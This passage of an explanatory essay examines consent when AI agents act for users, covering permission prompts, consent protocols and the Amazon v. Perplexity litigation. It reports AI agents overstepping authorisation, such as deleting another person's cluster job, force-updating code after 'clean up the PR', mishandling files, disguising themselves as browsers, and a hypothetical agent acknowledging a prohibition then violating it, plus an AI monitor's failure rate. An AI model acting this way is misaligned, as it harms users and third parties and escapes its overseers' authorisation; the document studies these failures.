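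An ownership check can also make an agent ask too often. In another of their examples, a hospital janitor clears a patient's room after visitors have left. The takeaway boxes belong to the patient, so the first algorithm would have the janitor ask about them, although everyone expects a cleaner to take rubbish away. Asking when in doubt is not always safe either. The get-well cards are there to cheer the patient up, and Sarathy and colleagues suggest that even asking to throw one out might be inappropriate, since the question would reveal that the janitor was considering it.

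Their paper proposes research and reports no experiment. The task would be harder for software agents than for a robot waiter. An agent that deals with people through a booking system can't use cues such as cutlery or facial expressions. If the system accepts a cancellation, that is no evidence of what the member wants, though it might look like consent. A waiter can also undo a mistake by putting the plate back. Under an affirmative standard, a gesture as clear as pushing the plate away could still count as consent.

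*A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024) argues that valid consent to AI-driven robots may be hard or even impossible to obtain, because people can't readily understand what the robots intend and can do. This is a strong objection to asking a patient for one general consent to a care robot, but a weaker one to a robot asking a customer "May I take your plate?", since the customer needs to understand only what will happen to the plate.

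### Effects that an agent doesn't see coming

Each action in the model comes with a list of its effects, which a person or program has to write. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that does part of this. It reads the name, description and inputs of each tool an agent can use, and uses a language model to label what the tool does. One label records whether the tool affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world.

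On 100 tools that Yan had not used to develop the program, its answer on that point matched the human annotators' answer 86.9% of the time. Yan had chosen many ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the program might do better on a more ordinary selection. But the annotators also judged the tools by their descriptions and never ran them, so the figure doesn't measure how often the program predicts real effects. The program also labels each tool rather than each use of it, so a "cancel booking" command would get the same label whether the booking was Bird's or a stranger's.

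Anthropic's check for Claude Code, its programming agent, does look at the particular command. In "auto mode", a separate AI model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computer cluster. The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to somebody else. Auto mode is designed to block such an attempt, and its default rules also cover changes to shared resources that the agent did not create. A rule like that might well have saved the first member's place at the gym. But a blocked agent tries another method or asks its own user, so the other owner still gets no say.

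Some effects of an agent's action come from what other people can infer from it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia, gives the example of a pet-care assistant whose delivery schedule could reveal when a house is empty. Someone who agrees to a delivery time is unlikely to consider that it could help burglars, and an agent listing the effects of its action would probably miss this too.

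### When the steps change after the yes

Jenkins and colleagues point out that most consent systems treat consent as a single event with a stated purpose. But an agent may work out its steps as it goes, try again when one fails, and hand parts of the task to other services. The person who consented at the start can't have agreed to steps that didn't exist yet.

If every change required a new consent, the agent would have to keep going back to ask. Apeiron suggests the consent should fix only the authorised action and the promised outcome, and let the agent choose the steps in between. This works for the borrowed car, because its owner rarely cares which roads the driver takes. But the steps in between may affect other people. If the agent could reach the agreed outcome only by using something that belongs to a third person, it would need that person's consent as well.

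Software also has difficulty determining whether earlier consent covers its next action. Anthropic tested the check in its auto mode on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The check let 17% of them through, a rough figure given so few cases. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to some code, and the check treated this as permission for a forced update, which can overwrite the code's history. Anthropic says it tried rewording the check's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

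Whether people give an agent permission depends on the situation. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study, software practitioners would grant a permission for one task and refuse it for another. Some wanted the agent to stay inside a particular folder. Practitioners were also more willing to agree when the action matched what they had asked for. A stored "yes, you may delete files" doesn't reflect these conditions unless the record also includes the task and the folder.

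### Failed attempts and borrowed permissions

An agent can disclose information even when an attempt fails. In an example from Jenkins and colleagues, an agent gives its user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another. The first restaurant still has the address even though the user never eats there.

The agent could do the same with information about somebody else, such as a guest's nut allergy. The guest may have agreed that her host could "tell the restaurant", without imagining that the agent would tell five. In Apeiron and colleagues' model, telling a different restaurant is a different action, so her consent to one disclosure would not cover the next. To avoid this problem, the model allows the authorisation to start only after a restaurant has confirmed a table. If the kitchen needs to know before it accepts the booking, the agent can ask, without naming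 her, whether it caters for nut allergies.

Consent becomes harder to trace when agents pass tasks to each other. Apeiron gives the example of a person who lets her agent send meeting invitations and share this permission with other agents. One of those agents then invites somebody she doesn't want there. Has she given up her right to decide who comes? She could settle this in advance with a narrower permission that lets other agents forward invitations only to people on her list.

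A version of this problem arises in Anthropic's own product, where one agent can assign work to another, called a subagent. To the subagent, the instruction looks like a message from the user, so the task appears authorised even if the first agent came up with it on its own. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the task can still be compared with what the user said. It checks the subagent's actions again before the results go back to the first agent.

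Notice that a person has withdrawn consent has to pass down the same chain. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent further along may keep acting on consent that the person has withdrawn, and that other services may have stored the data by then. Apeiron and colleagues avoid this in their algorithms by assuming that every agent can consult one up-to-date record of norms and events. Agents with different owners have no such shared record unless somebody builds one. Short expiry dates on consent help, because an agent that never hears about the withdrawal will still have to ask again soon.

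### How carefully people read the prompts

An agent could settle most of these doubts by asking, if people read every request. Jenkins and colleagues expect that asking about every decision would fail as cookie banners did, and figures on programming agents suggest they are right.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier company post. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. So Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

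Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing prompts with auto mode, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers were also working on a made-up project and had nothing of their own to lose. But people make similar mistakes with their own files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Since every report describes something that went wrong, the study can't show how often approval fails.

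Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be ordinary changes of mind about the work, not safety decisions. Still, people evidently read plans, so an agent might get more considered answers by telling someone once, in plain words, what it intends to do than by asking them about each command.

Setting rules in advance has worked less well. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved each action separately, some had an AI model review the actions, and the rest chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things. The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach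 than separate approval, and 14.5 points less than AI review, though both estimates have wide margins of error.

People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was ready to act. They then approved many of the requests, including 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under standing rules. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but having fewer questions to answer did not make them more careful.

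In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents tended to rely either on frequent prompts or on automatic review that users could barely see or control. Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found that none fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement.

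All these figures come from people supervising their own agents, not from the people affected, who usually know less about the task. The first member on the gym's list might read a message about their own booking more carefully than a programmer reads the fiftieth command they're asked to approve, but perhaps not if 30 other agents had messaged that member the same week.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest that an agent ask only when it departs from its expected path, and that certain actions have fixed barriers in the code. For the most sensitive decisions, they would have people prove who they are instead of clicking "yes". At the gym, the supplier could add the missing check on cancellations and let an agent pass it by showing the holder's recorded consent. The agent could then book free places without asking anybody, and would contact a holder only to ask for their place. This barrier is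 easy to write for bookings because the software already records who holds each one. Jenkins and colleagues leave open where to set the threshold for asking in general.

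## Can AI agents agree on behalf of the people they serve?

A gym member who gets swap offers from 30 other people's agents in a week could have their own agent answer them. Bird's agent would propose a swap and the member's agent would reply, without either person having to look at a screen. That would remove most of the burden of being asked, but whether the member has consented depends on how their agent arrived at its answer.

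Jones, Kaufman and Edenberg (2018), in *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent*, consider automation on both sides of a consent request. Software can give notice for the party seeking consent, and it can choose and communicate an answer for the person asked. Communicating an answer is a much smaller task than choosing one. The person's agent might pass on a decision the person has already made, apply preferences they have stated, or predict what they would say.

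### Passing on, applying and predicting

Passing on a decision raises the fewest problems. The member reads the offer and taps "yes", and the agent sends the reply. The reply has to match the tap, and Bird's agent needs some proof that the decision came from the member. The weak point is the description the member reads. If the member's own agent shortens the offer to "swap today's class for next week's" and leaves out the change of teacher, the member agrees without knowing about that change. Bird's side didn't cause the omission and can't see it. Passing on decisions also saves little time, because the member still has to read every offer.

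The member could save more effort by giving the agent a standing instruction, such as "Swap my place whenever I get a confirmed place in an evening class within seven days." The member consents by writing the instruction, and the agent only checks whether an offer fits it. The usual conditions for valid consent, including intention and attention, must therefore be met when the member writes it. Someone who ticks "flexible about class times" while setting up an app may have meant to describe their habits, not to let strangers take their place. The instruction also needs an expiry date and an easy way to cancel it, and the agent should ask the member about any offer that doesn't clearly fit.

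Instructions about data are harder to write than instructions about classes. According to the IEEE Computer Society's summary, Jones and colleagues think unpredictability is one of the special problems AI creates for consent, because AI systems connect information in ways nobody foresaw and find new uses for it. A member who lets the agent share their attendance record with "fitness researchers" can't predict everything the researchers' software might infer from it.

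Many people would also not bother to write instructions. *Agentizing Privacy Preferences Without Privatizing Data Protection Policy*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, raises the concern that consumers left to navigate privacy terms alone may recreate today's unequal relationship with companies, partly because the terms are dull to read. People who won't read a policy will probably keep the settings their agent's developer chose, just as most visitors didn't change the boxes on cookie banners.

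Prediction requires no effort from the member. If the member has accepted nine of the last ten swaps, the agent accepts the next one. But the member hasn't consented to that swap, even if the agent guessed correctly. Doctors accept a surrogate's judgement about an unconscious patient because nobody can ask the patient, whereas the agent can message the gym member and ask.

The member could authorise the agent to guess by telling it, "Use your judgement about swaps." This is real consent, much like letting a friend make decisions about your flat while you're abroad, and it covers the kinds of mistake the member could expect. It makes sense for small things. But an agent that predicts correctly 95% of the time and answers 200 requests a year will get ten wrong, probably on days that aren't ordinary. If this Tuesday is the only evening when the member's sister can look after the baby, past swaps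 don't show what the member wants. Predictions from past behaviour are least reliable when circumstances have changed, which is also when the member would most want to be asked.

Acting on a predicted "no" is much safer than acting on a predicted "yes". If the agent wrongly turns down a swap, the member misses a deal, but if it wrongly accepts one, the member loses their place. The agent could therefore use predictions to filter out offers the member would almost certainly refuse and show them the rest, without anyone needing to treat a prediction as consent.

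Jones and colleagues think that automation may improve on take-it-or-leave-it notices, but that the goal should be a partnership between the two sides, with responsive design and continual consent. On that view, the member's agent might be most useful after the member has agreed to something. For example, it could notice that the gym had started using attendance records for a new purpose and ask whether the member still agreed.

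### Contracts that nobody has read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, addressed part of this problem long before today's AI agents. Under section 14, as enacted in the Illinois General Assembly's *Automated transaction*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* has the same rule. A person can also make a contract with an electronic agent by doing something they are free not to do, such as clicking "buy", if they have reason to know that this will complete the deal.

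The drafters had simple systems in mind. For example, a carmaker's computer detects that parts are running low and sends an order, and the supplier's computer confirms it and arranges delivery. Without section 14, either company might try to escape the deal by arguing that no human had intended it. The drafters reasoned that the intention comes from the people who program and use the machines, so they treated an electronic agent as its user's tool. They also foresaw that some programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

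Section 14 removes only the objection that no human took part. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms, and a party can still claim fraud or mistake. The Act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. It lets people undo some of their own errors when they deal with somebody else's electronic agent, if the agent gave them no chance to correct the error, they report it promptly and they haven't benefited from it. That rule covers a member who types the wrong date, but a member whose agent gets the date wrong has to rely on the general law of mistake.

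Suppose Bird and the first member lived in Illinois, and their agents agreed overnight that the two would swap places. That agreement might be a binding contract. The member would also have consented to the swap if the member's agent had applied a clear standing instruction. If the agent had only guessed what the member wanted, there might still be a contract, but the member would not have consented.

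The law has a good reason to bind the member anyway, because Bird can't see how the member's agent reached its answer, and people who are held responsible for their tools are more likely to choose them carefully. That is a reason to make the member bear the loss, but it doesn't show that the member agreed to the swap. A member can also consent without making a contract. If the member gives Bird the place as a favour, the consent is valid, but there is normally no contract because Bird has promised nothing in return. The member can take back the favour before Bird uses it, whereas backing out of a contract may mean paying for the breach.

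European law pays more attention to what the user authorised. Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* that an agent's acceptance generally binds its user only within the authority the user gave it. An exception, apparent authority, can protect someone who reasonably believed that the agent had permission. The EU's updated digital identity rules would let an agent carry a certificate stating, for instance, that it may spend up to €100 for a named person, and a shop could check this before selling. Mistake, fraud and duress still invalidate consent, and Rida notes that the mistake may now come from an assistant's bad recommendation. She concludes that a person always does the consenting.

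Bird's agent could use such a certificate to verify that the member had authorized their agent to swap places, but not that the member wanted this particular swap.

### An entry for every clause

Two agents can form a contract under section 14 without leaving any record of how either understood its terms. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a way to create such a record. Kadaboina, an independent researcher, once built a system for a consumer technology company that recorded which version of its terms each user had accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the records proved that users had accepted the terms but not that anybody had understood them. Software can read every clause, and Kadaboina's proposal would require it to leave evidence that it did.

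The proposal has three kinds of record. A policy document contains a service's terms as separate clauses, each of which permits, forbids or requires something. A consent record contains the visiting agent's response to every clause, so the agent can't silently skip the inconvenient ones. An adherence event records which clause the agent checked before a particular action, what it decided and why. Kadaboina's demonstration used all three:

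1. A data-analysis service published a policy with three prohibitions. Visiting agents could not keep session data beyond a limit, combine it to profile people's behaviour, or pass it to third parties.
2. A marketing agent fetched the policy and declared that it wanted a report on customers without profiling individuals. It used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model to assess each clause, marked all three as understood and undisputed, and sent the service a consent record with the decision "accepted".
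3. The agent tried to request an analysis for behavioural profiling. The check matched this to the second prohibition, recorded the reason and blocked the request before the analysis could run.
4. The agent tried again, this time for statistical analysis. The check allowed it, and the service returned a summary.

An agent can also accept some clauses and dispute others, in which case the service has to block only the functions that the disputed clauses govern. The agent needs a new consent record if the policy changes, or if somebody changes the agent's model, tools or instructions. People don't need an equivalent of the rule about changes to the agent, but a new model may interpret the word "combine" differently from the model that accepted the clause, so the old acceptance no longer shows how the agent will behave.

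Kadaboina described the process in a formal language and used a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of events within set limits. It checked nine properties, including that no action happens without a consent record and that the agent never gets permission under a clause it disputes. All nine held for up to three policy changes, two changes to the agent and four recorded checks per consent. Kadaboina notes that this doesn't prove they hold for longer sequences. The model checker also tests only the rules of the process, so it can't show that an agent fills in the records honestly.

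The proposal's main weakness is that the agent itself reports that it has understood a clause. In the demonstration, the marketing agent also declared its own purpose, so an agent could presumably get a profiling job through by calling it statistical analysis. In a stricter mode, the service decides instead of the agent, but it still depends on what the agent tells it. Kadaboina accepts that a malicious agent could acknowledge a prohibition and then violate it, leaving false evidence behind, but argues that the acknowledgement would make bad faith easier to prove. This is a fair point about two companies that can sue each other, but it is less help to a gym member who never learns that anything happened.

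The system so far consists of the demonstration and some reference code that does not yet check signatures. Kadaboina reports no use beyond the demonstration. Gemini might assess the same clause differently on another run, so Kadaboina recommends a more predictable method for real use. Kadaboina expects the first users to be businesses whose agents already operate within one trusted organisation.

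In this system too, consent comes from the visitor, who accepts the host's terms. The gym or the member could protect a place on the waiting list only by acting as the host and publishing a clause against cancelling that place. In the demonstration, the agents analysed session data from people who had no part in the agreement.

### Signatures from both sides

If each organisation keeps its own log, they may have only two conflicting logs to settle a dispute. In *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, Mih (2026) proposes that both organisations sign a shared record. Suppose a travel agency's agent asks an airline's agent to move a booking to a later flight. The agency signs a request that names the airline, describes the change and expires after a set time. The airline's agent checks who signed the request and tests it against the airline's rules, such as whether the fare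 allows changes. The airline then signs a statement that gives the result for each rule and says whether it made the change, refused it or passed the request to a human, or records another outcome. Finally, each organisation signs an acknowledgement of the other's statement.

That last signature only acknowledges receipt, which under Mih's definition "does not assert agreement with the attestation's contents". A party that disputes the contents has to say so in a further record. Similarly, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an automatic acknowledgement proves that a message arrived but not that its contents match what the sender sent. A designer who stored acknowledgements as consent would therefore be recording agreement that the party may not have given.

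The design handles refusals well because it gives them the same signed record as completed actions. If the airline never answers, the record shows a timeout, which is clearly different from a yes. If the agency's software can't sign requests, the airline may still go ahead where its policy allows, but it has to mark the record as weaker.

Suppose two friends share that booking, and only one of them asked for the change. The second friend has signed nothing. The airline could have a rule requiring her consent, and its signed statement would show whether that rule was met, broken or not checked. But if the airline never wrote such a rule, the record would look complete, with strong evidence that the two organisations had moved her flight but no evidence that anyone had asked her.

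Mih's document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Mih submitted it as an individual, and no working group has adopted it. The 19 July 2026 version expires on 20 January 2027. It leaves the message formats for a later version, so two companies couldn't yet build compatible systems from it alone. Mih reports no organisations using it.

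### Letting individuals propose the terms

Under Kadaboina's proposal, the service writes the terms. IEEE 7012, a standard from the engineering association IEEE known as MyTerms, lets the individual propose them instead. *Your AI Agent Just Agreed to Something. Did You?* (Welsch, 2026) describes five ready-made agreements that both people and software can read. Under the strictest, a company provides its service without capturing any data, as a shop does when a customer pays cash. Others let the company use more data in return for more personal service. The agreements are maintained by Customer Commons, a nonprofit modelled on Creative Commons, which provides standard copyright licences.

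A choice among five agreements would make a good standing instruction for an agent. A person could spend ten minutes understanding the options, choose one and let their agent offer it to every website. If a site's agent proposed something else, the person's agent could refuse without asking them.

Welsch reports that the MyTerms standard went live in 2026, but that the protocols that would let two agents negotiate terms are still being built. Welsch, a consultant, expects companies to take part because customers who trust the terms share more useful information. That seems plausible for a financial planner but less so for a website that depends on advertising revenue, and Welsch gives no adoption figures. Unless a law requires them to consider the individual's terms, companies can ignore MyTerms as they ignored Do Not Track. The agreements also cover only a person's dealings with a company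 over their own data, so they wouldn't help with a stranger's place in a queue.

### A refusal that software can already read

Website owners can already use a file called robots.txt to list the parts of a site that automated visitors should leave alone. The file is only a request, and software can ignore it.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Only six had a statement that their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, respect robots.txt. Sixteen had no clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep software out) or how they access the web. Kadaboina describes these 16 as having no clear statement on obeying exclusion requests, but the Index's category is broader.

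Kadaboina also argues that agents that ignore such a basic signal can't be expected to honour subtler terms. Staufer and colleagues' figures don't show that agents ignore it, because they come from public information rather than tests of the agents. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) does report that 13.26% of requests from AI bots bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share. But this figure covers crawlers as well as agents acting for a user, and TollBit has an interest in the result because it runs a paywall that charges AI bots for website access.

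Developers also disagree about whether robots.txt applies to agents. Perplexity, which makes an AI browser called Comet, argues that an assistant fetching a page for its user works just like a human assistant. This is reasonable for a page that the user could open anyway, since robots.txt was designed for crawlers, but the argument is weak when the agent changes something. Staufer and colleagues point out that website operators cannot negotiate terms with such agents or verify that the agents follow them.

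An exchange of signed consents would also require agents to identify themselves, and at the end of 2025 few did so reliably. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that websites could confirm where they came from.

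Kadaboina's system builds on two protocols that had spread unevenly. Twenty agents supported the Model Context Protocol, which connects an agent to tools and data. Only six, all business platforms, supported Agent2Agent, which lets agents deal with each other directly. Bird's agent and the member's would probably have had no shared way to exchange consent.

### What a signed record can prove

Suppose all of this worked, and the member's agent signed a record accepting Bird's offer at 11:40. The record could show who accepted what, and when, as long as the signing key belonged to the member and nobody had stolen it. Mih leaves it to other systems to tie keys to organisations, and tying them to individual gym members would be at least as hard. The two sides could also rewrite the record together, so Kadaboina suggests storing a fingerprint of it in an outside log that neither controls. With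 those safeguards, the evidence would be far better than in the real gym case.

The record would not show that the member understood the offer. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer propose that whoever designs a consent request should have to produce reliable evidence that the person understands the terms that matter. They think this is affordable because companies already test people's understanding in online training on subjects such as ethics. If an agent answers the request, a passed test is not evidence that the member understands, since a language model can pass a quiz on terms its user has never seen. The member could instead take the test when writing a standing instruction, and one test could then support many swaps. If the agent only predicts the member's answers, the member has no occasion to take the test.

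People without agents don't appear in these records. Jones and colleagues use the term "Internet of other people's things" for connected devices that collect information about people who have no direct relationship with the system. If a homeowner's agent accepts every clause in a smart speaker's policy, the homeowner's record will be complete, but it won't include a dinner guest whose voice the speaker picks up.

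An agent that finds no other agent to negotiate with still lacks the affected person's affirmative consent, so it has to reach that person another way or leave their place alone. As agents become common, designers may be tempted to assume instead that someone without one has no objection. At the gym, a text message would be enough. The offer would also have to stay open for hours, because otherwise members whose agents reply within a second would get all the good swaps.

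## What do law and developers' rules require today?

Courts and lawmakers have so far paid more attention to the websites that agents enter than to people like the first member on the waiting list. In the leading American case, shoppers let an AI agent into their Amazon accounts, but Amazon told the agent's developer to keep it out.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The agent in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* is the Assistant, an optional part of Perplexity's Comet browser. Judge Milan Smith (2026) explains that when a user asks it to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to send a signal that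 would have identified the Assistant as an agent and let Amazon block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for not disclosing when its AI tool, Comet, was shopping for a real person. It brought the case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

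In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent, from Amazon. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user’s permission but without authorization by Amazon". Under her reasoning, Comet needed permission from both the user and Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a precedent, a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may shut out another company even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company.

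Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit soon put Chesney's ban on hold. The court lifted the ban on 4 August. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Judge Smith reasoned that an agent is a tool, not a person, so either Perplexity or the user must have accessed the site. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and he concluded that the user had accessed it with the Assistant's help.

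Amazon argued that the Assistant differs from an ordinary browser because it acts autonomously, under the direction of Perplexity's servers. Perplexity compared it to Apple's Safari filling in a customer's address at checkout. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make Amazon's customers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

The appeals court therefore decided only who had entered, not whether a customer's permission is enough without the platform's. Smith wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and he left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways for what the Assistant does.

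Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

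Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had narrowed the lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling did not rule this out, because Smith limited it to the facts then before the court. Neither company has won the case itself.

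### A right to send an agent

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that the law should start from the user's side. In their view, laws and terms of service written with web scrapers in mind give platforms nearly unlimited discretion to block agents, and few platforms distinguish a malicious bot from an agent that a customer has authorised. The paper was published in July, before the appeal ruling, when Chesney's two-permission requirement seemed to be becoming the standard.

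Under one proposal, anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. A delegate exercises the principal's entitlement and doesn't need a separate one. A doctor who ignores a patient's lawful surrogate, for example, ignores the patient. The agent must stay within what the user authorised and the limits that apply to the user, so the proposal would not have allowed Bird's agent to cancel another member's booking.

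One objection is that a gym can refuse to let a member lend her card to a friend. Pattison and colleagues reply that the friend gets a benefit she would otherwise have paid for, whereas an AI agent gets no private benefit and would never have been a customer. That is true of the software but less so of its developer. Perplexity receives screenshots of Amazon's pages and competes for the same shoppers' attention, so Amazon has some reason to treat it as more than the customer's browser.

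Their second principle is that platforms should disclose which agents they block and why, and agents should identify themselves and the people who authorised them. Where a person could have visited anonymously, the agent could show that somebody had authorised it without naming them. Pattison and colleagues think the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might already be able to treat secret blocking as deceptive if a platform sells access to its service without mentioning that it degrades customers' agents.

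Under the third principle, a platform may restrict agents only in proportion to a concrete risk. The restriction must suit its aim and be the mildest way to achieve it, and its disadvantages must not outweigh its benefits. Preventing fraud, avoiding overloaded servers and protecting other people's privacy are acceptable reasons, but protecting a competitive position is not. A support group may also keep agents out to remain a place for humans, though Pattison and colleagues would treat such spaces as exceptional.

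Under the three principles, the gym member matters only as a reason the gym might give for restricting agents. If the gym doesn't restrict agents, the principles give the member no say.

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, released for comment on 29 June 2026, includes some of these ideas. Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* explains that the Act would apply to platforms with more than 50 million US customers. These platforms would have to maintain an interface for agents that users had authorised, and could not unreasonably block them. Goodman (2026) writes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that an Amazon customer could choose her own agent, and that if she chose Amazon's Alexa instead, Amazon would have to make sure Alexa served her interests and not the company's. CBS News' *Consumers need protection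 from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that the FTC would keep a registry of trusted agents.

The draft would take away much of a large platform's power to refuse. It requires consent from the user, who must authorise the agent in a documented and revocable way. The agent also owes its duties of loyalty to the user, so the draft does little for somebody whose place the user wants.

### Whose interests does a platform's refusal protect?

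The weekend before it filed its amended complaint, Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's agent. Shoppers saw a message that an unauthorised agent had violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon was relying on the consent customers gave by accepting its terms, probably without reading them, to override the authorisation they had just deliberately given Muse.

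Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, told Bloomberg that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants. This consent rule is sensible, because a small restaurant that gets complaints about cold food after an app listed it without asking has a good case for refusing.

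According to Constantin, Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' passwords, scrapes account data and bypasses personalised recommendations. Meta had already said that Muse can't see users' passwords or payment methods. The complaint about recommendations is the weakest, because customers who don't want them are entitled to ignore them. If Muse does store passwords, that is a serious risk, but a security standard for agents would address it without excluding agents that comply.

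Whether agents should have to identify themselves is harder to settle, because Perplexity has little reason to label its agent if Amazon uses the label to block it, and Amazon can't treat authorised agents differently when it can't recognise them. A duty to identify agents would therefore be fair only alongside some limit on blocking them, as Pattison and colleagues propose.

Platforms also complain about costs. Some told Pattison and colleagues informally that an agent answering one user's question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. Most automated traffic, though, still comes from programs that collect training data, and the proposal would not protect those programs. Platforms that depend on advertising also worry that agents don't look at ads. Pattison and colleagues answer that the law already lets people use ad blockers, and that agents could make small payments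 for what they read. But those payments would need to become common before they could support a newspaper.

Perplexity says that Amazon really wants to protect its advertising. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity's remark that agents "don’t have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising". The Decoder's *US appeals court allows Perplexity's AI shopping agent back on Amazon* mentions that Amazon also has its own AI shopping tools, Rufus and Buy For Me. Judge Smith found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon's claim that the Assistant might miss the best price was too abstract. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

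Amazon is an affected party with a right to its own servers, but its refusals also help it keep rivals away from its customers. The gym member should be able to refuse a swap without giving a reason, since Bird loses only a place he had no right to. When Amazon refuses an agent, it overrides the choices of the many customers who want to use one. It seems fair to ask a company in that position for its reasons. A small website that can't afford the extra traffic is more like the gym member, and Warner's threshold of 50 million customers would leave it free to refuse.

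### What agency law offers to outsiders

Human agents, such as estate agents and brokers, have dealt with other people on their clients' behalf for centuries. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare the law that governs them with how computer scientists think about software agents. Both fields have worked out how to get an agent with incomplete instructions to do what its principal wants and no more. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have neglected the agent's loyalty and its dealings with third parties, which are both central to agency law.

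Disclosure gives third parties much of their protection. If a broker says she is buying a painting for a named client, the contract is normally between the seller and the client. If she conceals the client, the seller can generally hold her to the contract too, which gives her a good reason to say whom she works for. A software agent can't be a party to a contract and has no money, so the seller can't hold it liable if it hides its principal. To encourage disclosure in the same way, a rule for AI agents would have to place the risk of liability on the person or company behind the software.

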